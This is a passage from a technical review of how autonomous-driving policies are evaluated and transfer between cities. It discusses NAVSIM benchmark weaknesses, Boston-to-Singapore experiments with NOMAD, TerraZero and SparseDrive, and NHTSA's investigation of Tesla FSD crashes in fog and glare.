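Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, show more directly how little a NAVSIM score can depend on the traffic. They took a planner named DrivoR and removed its camera images. In their place they supplied stored representations of up to ten earlier drives that had passed within 20 metres of the same spot. These contain the layout of the road and perhaps how busy it usually is, but nothing about the vehicles and pedestrians present now. After further training on these memories, the planner did almost as well as with cameras:

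| DrivoR's input besides its own motion and route command | Collision score | Progress | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 99.0 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 98.3 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| Neither | 96.1 | 62.8 | 72.9 |

DiffusionDrive, with its cameras working, scores 88.0 on the same test.

The memory planner drove more cautiously, especially where traffic was likely to be dense. This helps its score because NAVSIM multiplies the whole score by a penalty for a collision, while slow progress lowers only one part of an average. The car's own motion also helped. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes in which the planner stopped at a crossing or a red light, and in most of them the car was already braking at the start. In the test described in *NAVSIM* (2024), the policy makes a single plan, which can continue that braking.

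The same replacement caused much larger losses on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, two closed-loop tests. The result is therefore a warning about one kind of test, on streets with earlier recordings. It shows that DrivoR could ignore other road users when it has cameras and lose very little, but not that it does ignore them.

A software flaw can make the scores even harder to interpret. NAVSIM's second version doesn't penalize a policy for breaking certain rules if the recorded human driver broke them too. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* that a fresh installation could make the simulated human path diverge from the recorded one and break rules, so policies received credit they hadn't earned. They recommend running policies that can't see other road users as a routine check.

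Safety that comes from short plans is also easily lost. DiffusionDrive planned half the human's distance on the nuScenes frames, and the dark filter raised its planned speed by 37%. If its planned distance grew in proportion, it would reach about 69% of the human's, with no better response to the pedestrian. The plans may be short partly because the images are unfamiliar, since DiffusionDrive's progress score over the whole NAVSIM test is 82.2, not far below the human driver's 87.5.

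### Predictions from Boston tested in Singapore

Yang and colleagues also tested whether results from one city hold in another. They examined 88 nuScenes frames from Boston, where traffic drives on the right, and wrote down seven predictions before calculating anything on 148 frames from Singapore, where it drives on the left. The test covers five policies and excludes Alpamayo-1.5 because NVIDIA released it after the predictions were fixed.

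Four predictions held. Darkening the scene shifted every policy's plan more than erasing the pedestrian did. SimLingo again collided most often, and erasing the pedestrian changed its collision rate by only 2.7 percentage points. The policies ranked in nearly the same order by planned distance in both cities, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

The fourth successful prediction concerned steadiness, meaning how little a plan changes when a pedestrian who required no reaction is erased. Yang and colleagues score this as $\exp(-\bar D/0.5\,\text{m})$, so a change of 10 centimetres gives 0.82. The correlation between the cities was 0.60, exactly the minimum they had set, and SimLingo was the least steady in both. A random order of five policies would meet that prediction about 9% of the time.

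Exact values did not transfer from Boston. Only 60% of 15 measurements fell within the Boston confidence intervals, below the predicted minimum of more than 70%. For DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2, the upper limit of the combined safety score was above the predicted 0.15. The last failed prediction was about the angle between the plan changes caused by darkness and those caused by erasing the pedestrian. This angle was related to differences between the cities in the opposite way from the prediction.

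Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 frames are enough to show that lighting matters more than the pedestrian for every policy, and 51 to show that four of the six plan a different distance from the human. Measuring the response to danger takes hundreds of frames, because few contain a pedestrian who requires a reaction.

### Leaderboard rank and distance from pedestrians

In a further, exploratory analysis, the target was how often each policy's plan stayed at least 1.5 seconds away from the pedestrian in Singapore scenes from NAVSIM in which the car was moving. The table gives the opposite, the share of plans that came closer, next to the NAVSIM scores:

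| Policy | Score, all 783 Singapore scenes | Score, 246 scenes near pedestrians | Plans less than 1.5 seconds from the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.683 | 0.414 | 20.7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.663 | 0.788 | 19.5% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.652 | 0.371 | 22.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.535 | 0.775 | 13.4% |
| LTF | 0.509 | 0.774 | 15.9% |
| SimLingo | 0.359 | 0.617 | 56.1% |

The overall NAVSIM ranking had a correlation of 0.09 with the target, and the ranking by open-loop error on nuScenes had a correlation of 0.43. Steadiness in Boston did better, at 0.83, but so did two measures that need no edited images, the rate of planned collisions with pedestrians on nuScenes (0.81) and the share of close approaches in Boston (0.77). Measuring distance from pedestrians seems to predict which policies will come too close about as well as steadiness does, though the edited images help explain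 why they do.

With six policies, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. None of these correlations does, but a value of 0.43 doesn't rule out a strong relation either.

The choice of scenes seems to explain much of the mismatch. Calculations from the published table show that ranking the policies by their NAVSIM scores near pedestrians, instead of over all scenes, raises the correlation with the target from 0.09 to 0.66. Both figures come from the same group of scenes, so this is not a forecast. Singapore was also a new site only relative to the Boston frames. Five of the policies had trained on data like the NAVSIM scenes, so their overall rank was a poor guide to their behaviour around pedestrians even on familiar data.

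## Driving in a new city and on the other side of the road

Boston and Singapore differ in road layout, drivers' habits and which side of the road people drive on. Two public datasets of driving recordings, nuPlan and nuScenes, cover both cities, so researchers can train a policy in one and test it in the other. The Check-Up also compared the two cities, but it used policies that other developers had already trained, some on data from both.

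In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where it succeeded in 42% of cases. They then used their method, NOMAD, to train it further in simulation on Singapore's map, without recordings of local drivers. Its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on the stage of training they chose.

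### What the move costs an imitator

The simulator gives the Boston policy the car's speed and goal, the positions of nearby vehicles, and the nearby lanes and road edges from the map, but no camera images. The policy slightly changes the car's position and direction ten times a second. It learned by behaviour cloning from 3,200 nuPlan scenarios of nine seconds each, about eight hours of driving.

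The closed-loop test used 800 scenarios per city, with a copy of the policy driving every moving vehicle. A vehicle succeeded if it came within two metres of its goal within nine seconds. Wang and colleagues also trained a second policy on Singapore drivers and tested both policies on mirrored maps, which put the other city's traffic on the side of the road that the policy was trained on.

| Training city | Same city | Other city | Other city, mirrored |
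|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

The first policy's success rate fell by 13.5 percentage points when it moved from Boston to Singapore. It had already failed almost half the time in Boston, so making up that drop can explain less than half of the later rise to around 90%. Wang and colleagues attribute imitation's weak performance to the small amount of data and to errors that accumulate during the drive.

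Mirroring Singapore's map recovered only 1.7 of the 13.5 points, so the side of the road seems to explain little of the loss in this test. Differences such as narrower lanes probably explain more. But the test penalizes driving on the wrong side only lightly, because the typical Singapore scenario contains just three vehicles, about half of them moving. A car in the wrong lane may not meet another vehicle within nine seconds, though the same mistake would be far more dangerous in heavy traffic.

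The types of failure also suggest that road layout was the main difficulty:

| Outcome | Boston policy in Singapore | After NOMAD | Singapore policy in Boston | After NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed after leaving the road | 36.0% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 2.4% |
| Failed after a collision | 3.9% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 2.6% |
| Ran out of time only | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |

Some vehicles both left the road and collided, so they count in both of the first two rows. The simulation continues after a collision or a departure from the road, and under the published definition a vehicle that then reaches its goal still succeeds, so a success rate of 90% can include unsafe drives. Only 88% of replayed human drives reached the goal, presumably because the simulator rounds each movement to one of a fixed set of steps.

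### Practising on the local map

NOMAD starts with the Boston policy and a map of Singapore, and works as follows:

1. A program places vehicles at random on the lanes of 3,200 map sections, eight times per section. It gives each vehicle a speed suited to the road and a goal further along the lanes.
2. Copies of one policy drive all the moving vehicles. This is self-play, in which a policy learns by interacting with copies of itself.
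3. Each vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more points, with a penalty for departing from the way the Boston policy drives.

The penalty is there because the points reward only arrival and the avoidance of accidents. A policy could earn them while swerving or accelerating in ways that no human would. NOMAD therefore maximises

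$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{points}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^0(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t)\big)\right]$$

where $J_{\text{points}}$ is the reinforcement-learning objective, $\pi^0$ the Boston policy, $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training, $o_t$ what the vehicle observes at step $t$, and $H$ the number of steps. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the Boston policy chooses equally often between two actions. If the new policy chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is about 0.5, and at 99% and 1% it is about 1.6. The new policy can thus come to prefer one action at a moderate cost, but pays more and more for ruling out something a Boston driver might do. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.08 for every pair of cities.

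Training took a billion steps, or 72 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The practice traffic was not very realistic. Nearly all the vehicles were moving, and in a typical scene they were 124 metres from their nearest neighbour, compared with 27 metres in the recorded scenarios. This sparse traffic was still enough, which is consistent with the types of failure, because a car can learn to stay on a narrow road without other vehicles nearby.

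Wang and colleagues did use Singapore recordings to estimate traffic density and to replace the missing speed limits with the highest recorded starting speed on each map section. This information doesn't specify how to drive, and a city could supply it from other sources. Moderate errors in the density made little difference, but large ones lowered the success rate.

Wang and colleagues used the test scenarios to choose the best stages of training, which could have inflated the result, but success rates were about the same on 800 new scenarios. The vehicles also did not depend on sharing one policy, since success hardly changed when vehicles from five separate training runs were mixed. However, all five policies had learned in the same way, so this test does not show how well they would drive among human drivers in Singapore, who learned differently.

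### Keeping left into oncoming traffic

In one scenario described by Wang and colleagues, the Singapore policy controls four vehicles on a curved road in Boston. It keeps to the left, as in Singapore, although Boston's traffic keeps to the right. One car drifts into the oncoming lane and hits another head-on after 3.6 seconds. A third car drifts left until it leaves the road. By the end, three of the four have collided, two have left the road and none has reached its goal. After training with NOMAD on Boston's map, the policy keeps to the right, and all four vehicles reach their goals without an accident.

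The policy had the map throughout, including the lanes, but in the Singapore recordings "keep left" and "stay in a lane that goes your way" always led to the same action, so imitating them did not favor the second rule. Keeping left worked as a shortcut, like the cones at CARLA's construction sites. Practice in Boston distinguished the two rules, because keeping left there caused collisions and stopped vehicles from reaching their goals.

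The Boston policy made the opposite mistake in Singapore, where two cars drifted to the right and met head-on after 3.3 seconds. Such cases show that a change in driving side can cause a failure by itself, even though mirroring the map improved the average only slightly. NOMAD also helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, where people drive on the same side.

### Self-play on American maps

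Policies may not always need to train on the local map. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play alone. One policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, and another whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748.

The realism score, which runs from 0 to 1, compares simulated vehicles with recorded ones on speed, acceleration, distance from other vehicles, position on the road and other measures. Wu and colleagues used it to test five policies. A third policy, trained on Waymo's maps, scored 0.753 in Singapore, slightly higher than the two discussed above. Four of the five, including this one, had trained only where traffic keeps to the right.

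Besides the map, TerraZero's simulator varies the size of the vehicles, how sharply they steer and accelerate, and how much each part of the reward counts. It also adds parked cars, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians, and sometimes hides the goal. Wu and colleagues credit this variation for the transfer to Singapore. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not train a policy without the variation for comparison.

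TerraZero's maps record the direction of every lane, and the reward penalises travel against it. A policy that has learned to follow lane directions therefore needs no new rule to drive on the left in Singapore, although the paper calls this behaviour "emergent". Each test drive also began from a recorded position, so the cars started on the correct side, and the scored part lasted only eight seconds.

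The difference of 0.001 is weak evidence of equal driving, because each result rests on about 100 scenarios and policies with similar realism scores can drive very differently. In Wang and colleagues' test, the Boston and Singapore imitators scored 0.680 and 0.701 for realism in Singapore, but their success rates differed by 13 points. Wu and colleagues also don't list the direction of travel among the components of realism.

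A second score takes the lowest of four measures: collisions the car caused, staying on the road, direction of travel and time to collision. The five policies averaged 0.833 on this score in Singapore, one of the highest results for any city, so widespread driving on the wrong side is unlikely. The other vehicles in this test only replayed their recorded movements.

### Whether imitation is to blame

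Wang and colleagues' imitator failed in Singapore, and Wu and colleagues' self-play policies did not noticeably suffer there. It would be easy to conclude that imitation prevents a policy from generalising, but the two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Boston imitator | NOMAD | TerraZero, US maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Imitation | Imitation, then self-play | Self-play |
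| **Maps** | Boston | Boston, then Singapore | US cities |
| **Inputs** | Object positions and map | Object positions and map | Object positions and map |
| **Success in Singapore** | 42% | 87% to 94% | Not measured |
| **Realism in Singapore** | 0.680 | 0.757 to 0.770 | 0.747 |

The realism scores in the last row come from different test set-ups, so they don't show whether NOMAD or TerraZero is more realistic. Wu and colleagues didn't test an imitation policy trained on the same maps, which would have been the most direct comparison.

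Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that imitation is not the only cause of poor transfer. They gave the Boston imitator the same amount of self-play, but in Boston instead of Singapore. It then did better in Singapore than imitation alone, but much worse than NOMAD, so self-play in a single city was not enough. The policy was still penalized for departing from Boston drivers' behavior, and its training lacked most of TerraZero's variation. Either could explain why it transferred less well than TerraZero's policies.

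Map variety is a third possible explanation, though probably not the main one. One TerraZero policy trained on only five artificial CARLA towns, yet its average realism across all the test cities was 0.720, compared with 0.731 for the best of the five policies.

Imitation also made the driving more human-like. A policy trained in Singapore by self-play from scratch, with NOMAD's simple reward, reached its goals almost every time but drove less like a human than NOMAD did. TerraZero drives fairly realistically without imitation, but it uses a much more detailed reward that includes terms for comfort, speed and lane position.

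The experiments show that a policy trained in right-hand traffic can drive on the left as long as it receives an accurate map. They don't establish which part of the training makes this possible.

### Policies that drive from camera images

Like PlanT 2.0, NOMAD and TerraZero receive true object positions, but a policy that uses cameras must also handle unfamiliar buildings, road markings and vegetation. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, only on the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore (*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*). The test was open-loop, and path error here means displacement error.

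| Location | Path error | After adaptation | Planned collisions | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Path error rose by 74% to 116%. Holland Village had five times as many planned collisions as Queenstown, so a single average for Singapore would hide large differences between districts.

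Some of the increase could come from the routes being harder rather than unfamiliar, since no policy trained in Singapore drove the same districts. A separate experiment makes this less likely. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of SparseDrive in one city and then continued its training with recordings from the other. After this additional training, its path error was 0.544 metres in Singapore and 0.671 metres in Boston, so Singapore was evidently no harder than Boston once the policy had trained on recordings from there.

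### Adapting during the drive

Test-time adaptation means adjusting a policy while it is in use, without correct answers from a human. Fang and colleagues' method changes only 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters and takes about 18 milliseconds per camera frame. It uses two signals. The first is the network's confidence in its object detections, on the assumption that confident detections are more often right. The second is the difference between the car's actual position and the position the policy had planned for that moment.

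After each frame, the method calculates a small change to the parameters, limits how far they can move from their recent average, and keeps the change only if it brings the earlier plan closer to the car's actual position. The share of the lost accuracy that this recovers is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{E_{\text{before}}-E_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{before}}-E_{\text{Boston}}}$$

where $E$ is the path error. In One-North, that is $(1.06-0.90)/(1.06-0.61)$, or 35.6%. The figure was 21.3% in Queenstown and 9.9% in Holland Village, where the error had risen most. For planned collisions, recovery ranged from 8.0% to 45.5%. At least 64% of the increase in path error therefore remained in every district.

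The open-loop test may overstate how well the method would work on a road. The car's actual position comes from a recording, so the second signal gives the policy information about where a human driver in Singapore went. If the policy were driving, the car would mostly go where the policy had planned, and the signal would contain much less information about good local driving.

Path error is also a poor guide to danger here. Fang and colleagues selected scenes with strong interaction between vehicles, which made up less than 5% of the Singapore test data. In these scenes, the Boston-trained policy's path error was 0.84 metres, lower than the average for any of the three districts. Yet 1.15% of its plans led to a collision, more than twice the highest district average. Adaptation reduced the collision rate to 0.29%, although with so few scenes, these rates can reflect only a handful of collisions.

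### How much local driving a policy needs

Developers who can collect recordings in the new city have better options. RoCA, the method that Yasarla and colleagues developed at Qualcomm, a chip company, stores descriptions of typical driving situations, each paired with a path that a human drove. For a new scene, it finds the best-matching group of situations and combines their paths:

$$\hat p=\bar w+\kappa(e,B)\,\kappa(B)^{-1}\,\tilde W$$

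Here $e$ is the network's description of the new scene, $B$ the stored descriptions in the group, $\bar w$ the group's average path, and $\tilde W$ the difference between each stored path and that average. The function $\kappa$ measures similarity. If the new scene resembles none of the stored ones, $\kappa(e,B)$ is close to zero and the prediction is close to the average path. The method, a Gaussian process, also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is highest in such cases.

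Yasarla and colleagues use these predictions to train the main policy, and the uncertainty to choose which local recordings to add. The table gives the path error in Singapore of the small SparseDrive after training in Boston:

| Singapore training data | Ordinary training, random selection | RoCA, selection by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 m | 0.791 m |
| 5% | 0.891 m | 0.673 m |
| 10% | 0.839 m | 0.604 m |
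| 15% | 0.823 m | 0.561 m |
| All | 0.544 m | 0.492 m |

With ordinary training, 15% of the data gave less than a quarter of the improvement that all of it gave, while RoCA came close to the full improvement with the same share. Choosing which 15% to use was only part of the reason, because RoCA reached an error of 0.633 metres with a random 15%. RoCA also learned from Singapore images without recorded paths, which reduced the error to 0.711 metres.

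The collision rates are less informative because the validation set is small. Ordinary training on 5% of the data raised the rate from 0.174% to 0.198%, but the set has only about 6,000 samples from both cities. A rate of 0.174% would be about ten collisions in the whole set, and the Singapore part is smaller. Like the adaptation results, all of these results come from an open-loop test.

More recordings are not always the best way to improve a policy for a new city. The imitator trained on 3,200 Singapore scenarios succeeded there in 55% of cases, far less often than NOMAD, which used no Singapore recordings. A policy trained with both the recordings and self-play was only modestly better than NOMAD. TerraZero takes only maps from its data sets, and the amount of data made little difference to it. Las Vegas supplied several times as many scenes as Boston or Singapore, but the policy trained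 only on Las Vegas did about as well in other cities as one trained on all four. It had no advantage in Las Vegas either, where every policy had its lowest safety score.

These comparisons don't show whether a camera-based policy benefits more from additional cities or from additional hours in the same city. Testing this would require training sets of equal size from different numbers of cities. TerraZero's results can't settle the question for camera-based policies because its own policies don't have to recognise anything in an image.

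Companies still tend to collect data locally. Wang and colleagues cite an April 2025 news report that Waymo would begin in Tokyo with test rides by human drivers. They also cite an account by the developer Wayve of driving in 500 cities. They write that large pretrained models can drive in a new city without local data if the city is close enough to the training distribution, but that cities with distinctly different traffic patterns still require local recordings.

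Local customs may be the hardest part of driving in a new city to learn from a map. NOMAD's vehicles meet only copies of themselves during training, so they can't learn when a Singapore driver would give way. The realism score compares their movements with those of local drivers, but it doesn't directly assess signalling, horn use or courtesy gestures.

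## Fog, dust and sun glare on public roads

Within minutes, fog or a low sun can put a car outside the conditions it handles well, even on its usual route. Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD uses cameras to steer, accelerate and brake, but a human driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary.

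### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and four such reports prompted the investigation. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had FSD engaged and crashed after entering an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car in the fatal crash as a 2021 Model Y and the other three as Model 3s.

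The main events so far are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla with FSD engaged kills a pedestrian |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to its visibility warnings |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.41 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.20 million vehicles |
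| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of them |

An engineering analysis is NHTSA's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. By the time it upgraded the investigation, NHTSA had counted nine crashes. The five additional crashes left the reported toll at one person killed and one injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists six more recent incidents for analysis, in addition to the nine. The 3.20 million vehicles are all those equipped with FSD, and many of their owners may not use it.

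The investigation was apparently still open in mid-October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which covers a Tesla that hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

### Failing to see and failing to warn

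In 2024 NHTSA asked whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. Since March 2026 it has focused more narrowly on the degradation detection system, the software meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software in mid-2021, when it began to phase out radar and rely on cameras alone.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The software therefore failed both to perceive the road and to recognise that its perception had become unreliable.

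Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that its update to the warning software might have affected three of them if the cars had had it at the time. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 2024 update also changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the reasons and for any studies of how this affected drivers. It has also asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. Raising the alarm threshold, which made SelfOracle miss more failures, can also delay warnings. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 75 metres to stop, but a warning one second before impact leaves only 30 metres.

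### Tesla's response

Little of Tesla's response is public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), filed in December 2024, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, saying that competitors could use them and others might use them to smear the brand. A later response was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla did not answer an emailed request for comment when the investigation opened, Transport Topics reported in *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Under Investigation by NHTSA*.

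Tesla's general defence, as described in a report on a separate NHTSA investigation of FSD, is that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. FIPA, a Canadian freedom-of-information group, republished the report.

NHTSA has compared 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, with that position and asked whether each is accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla claimed that FSD can drive in a whiteout. A driver who believed either statement would have less reason to take over when the road is no longer visible.

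### What nine crashes can establish

The nine crashes show that the warnings sometimes came late or not at all. Because NHTSA selected crashes in which visibility was poor, they can't be used to estimate how much more often FSD crashes in fog than in clear weather. Calculating a rate would require the distance FSD has driven in fog, dust and glare. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

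The software probably differed between crashes too. Tesla began giving customers version 12 of FSD, in which a neural network replaced most of the hand-written driving code, around the start of 2024. The car in the fatal crash of November 2023 was therefore probably running an older version. If so, the crash is poor evidence of how a policy trained end to end generalises. NHTSA has asked for the version installed in each car.

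No one outside Tesla can say whether the conditions were out-of-distribution, because the training data are not public. Tesla's cars have driven enormous distances, and their recordings very likely include some fog and a lot of low sun, but we don't know how much of this Tesla selected for training. Even if fog was common in the training data, the policy might still have failed, because fog also hides objects.

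### Unfamiliar images and uninformative images

A car hidden in thick fog may leave no trace in the image, in which case no amount of training on fog would help a camera-based policy detect it. By contrast, a policy could learn to stop for an object that is unfamiliar but easy to see, such as a crocodile on the road.

A standard formula for fog gives the contrast $C$ between an object and the fog behind it at distance $d$:

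$$C(d)=C_0\,e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $C_0$ is the contrast close up and $\beta$ measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which the contrast of a black object falls to 5%. If visibility is 50 metres, the contrast at 100 metres is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. In an image with 256 evenly spaced brightness levels, that is less than one level, so the object can vanish when the camera rounds its measurements. With 4,096 levels, the difference would be about ten levels, though sensor noise could still hide it.

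On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If the phrase means that the network reads raw sensor values instead of a processed image, this method could well preserve faint contrasts that processing would remove. But it could not recover anything from a pixel that the sun has driven to its maximum value, because the pixel then has the same value whatever lies behind the glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, the test results, and a list of the cars and software versions that use the method.

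The two causes can be separated, at least in principle. Let $\pi_{\text{clear}}$ be a policy trained without fog and $\pi_{\text{fog}}$ the same network trained with plenty of it. Let $R^*$ be the lowest average loss that any policy could achieve in fog with the same cameras. Then

$$R_{\text{fog}}(\pi_{\text{clear}})=R^*+\big[R_{\text{fog}}(\pi_{\text{fog}})-R^*\big]+\big[R_{\text{fog}}(\pi_{\text{clear}})-R_{\text{fog}}(\pi_{\text{fog}})\big]$$

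The first term is the loss due to information missing from the images. The second is the additional loss of a policy that has trained on fog but uses the images imperfectly, and the third is the loss from unfamiliarity with fog. Suppose the policy trained without fog makes a wrong decision in 30% of foggy scenes, the one trained with fog in 12%, and the best possible policy in 10%. Missing information then accounts for 10 percentage points, imperfect use of the images for 2, and unfamiliarity for 18.

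To measure how much of a driving policy's trouble in fog comes from not having trained on it, a developer can train the policy on fog and repeat the test. Lambertenghi and colleagues' network handled real sun glare better after retraining, so its earlier trouble with glare was at least partly due to its training.

$R^*$ is harder to find because nobody has the best possible policy. One approach is to show the recorded camera frames to people or to a detector built for fog. If either can find the vehicle ahead, the frames contained enough information to detect it. If both fail, that information may have been missing, but a better detector might still find the vehicle. The test has to use the camera's frames because a driver's view through the windscreen may be better or worse.

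A second sensor provides another check. If radar picks up a car that neither people nor detectors can find in the camera images, the camera probably didn't capture the information needed to detect it. NHTSA is pursuing a related comparison. It now wants the test records and internal communications behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla submitted in response to the first information request.

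Testers can also change an image without removing any information. A photographic negative looks strange, but anyone can reverse it exactly, so a policy that fails on negatives fails because they are unfamiliar. Fog, heavy blur and saturated pixels can't be reversed exactly because they remove information. The synthetic dust storm and night scenes in the nine-condition experiment may have combined both problems, since redrawing a scene can hide parts of the road as well as make it look different.

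NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility focuses on missing information. It covers conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", and NHTSA notes that wipers may clear rain, headlights may clear darkness, and exposure adjustments may deal with bright light. A road lit by headlights at night could therefore fall outside the definition even if it is unfamiliar to a policy trained in daylight.

Some failures can't be blamed on missing information. Suppose that an obstacle becomes visible only at 50 metres, and that the car reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². The car hits the obstacle at about 92 km/h if it was travelling at 108 km/h, but stops just in time if it was travelling at 69 km/h. Although the image may contain nothing about the obstacle, it usually shows the fog clearly, which is enough reason to slow down. For the same reason, the late warnings are harder to blame on missing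 information than the undetected vehicles are.

Two of NHTSA's requests of July 2026 correspond roughly to the two causes. NHTSA asks in Request 8 how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. In Request 15, it asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of its visibility failsafe, and how many correct and false alarms there were. The answers to Request 15 could show whether fog was rare in the failsafe's training data, but not whether it was rare in the training data for the network that drives the car.

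### Who decides when the car may drive

An operational design domain protects people only if the car stays within it. Someone has to decide before a trip whether the conditions are acceptable, and the car or its supervisor has to detect when they change. The car then has to slow down, stop or hand over control in time.

With FSD, the driver is largely responsible for deciding whether conditions are suitable. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) notes that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. A driver who doesn't know this relies on the system's warning as the last safeguard, and loses that safeguard if the warning comes late.

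A robotaxi company can decide where and when its whole fleet drives. Waymo limits its driverless rides to defined service areas and has suspended them during severe storms. It also began testing in snow before offering passengers rides in it. In 2017 it sent cars with safety drivers to Michigan for winter testing, while its first public passengers were riding in Phoenix, where snow is very rare. Its cars carry radar and laser scanners as well as cameras, so they have other sensors to use when one kind performs poorly.

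Even if a company restricts service in bad weather, its cars still have to detect bad conditions, because a fog bank can form in the middle of a trip and there is no driver to take over. And if the company keeps its cars off the road in heavy snow, a low crash rate doesn't show how they would drive in it.

### What approval rules ask for

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. Countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations require approval before sale. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways without constant supervision by the driver. (Supervised systems such as FSD come under a different one, Regulation 171.)

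Under Regulation 157, a manufacturer must have a strategy for conditions that shorten the range of the sensors. The system might slow down, return control to the driver, or not switch on at all. The approval authority combines a review of the manufacturer's safety case with a drive on public roads and track tests, such as stopping for an obstacle or reacting to a vehicle that cuts in. The track tests take place in conditions that allow the system to be active. If a system correctly does not operate in fog, its steering there does not have to be tested, but the safety case depends on its ability to recognise fog.

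The regulation doesn't require every manoeuvre to be tested in every combination of weather, light and road. There would be too many combinations to manage. Much therefore depends on which conditions the manufacturer and the authority select.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without any part failing. For example, a camera blinded by the sun may be working as designed, so checking for faulty parts would not reveal the problem. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Under it, developers should reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not set a fixed number of kilometres to drive in fog.

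Fog, dust and glare are among the known hazards, so a developer following the standard would need evidence that the car drives safely down to the minimum visibility it accepts and recognises when visibility falls below that minimum.

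## What a clean test in familiar conditions can prove

A manufacturer can test a car in only some of the conditions it will meet, so whoever approves it has to infer how it will do in the rest. A test without failures is good evidence of how the car performs in the tested conditions. To apply the result more widely, the approver also needs to know how often each condition occurs and something about how the policy behaves in untested conditions.

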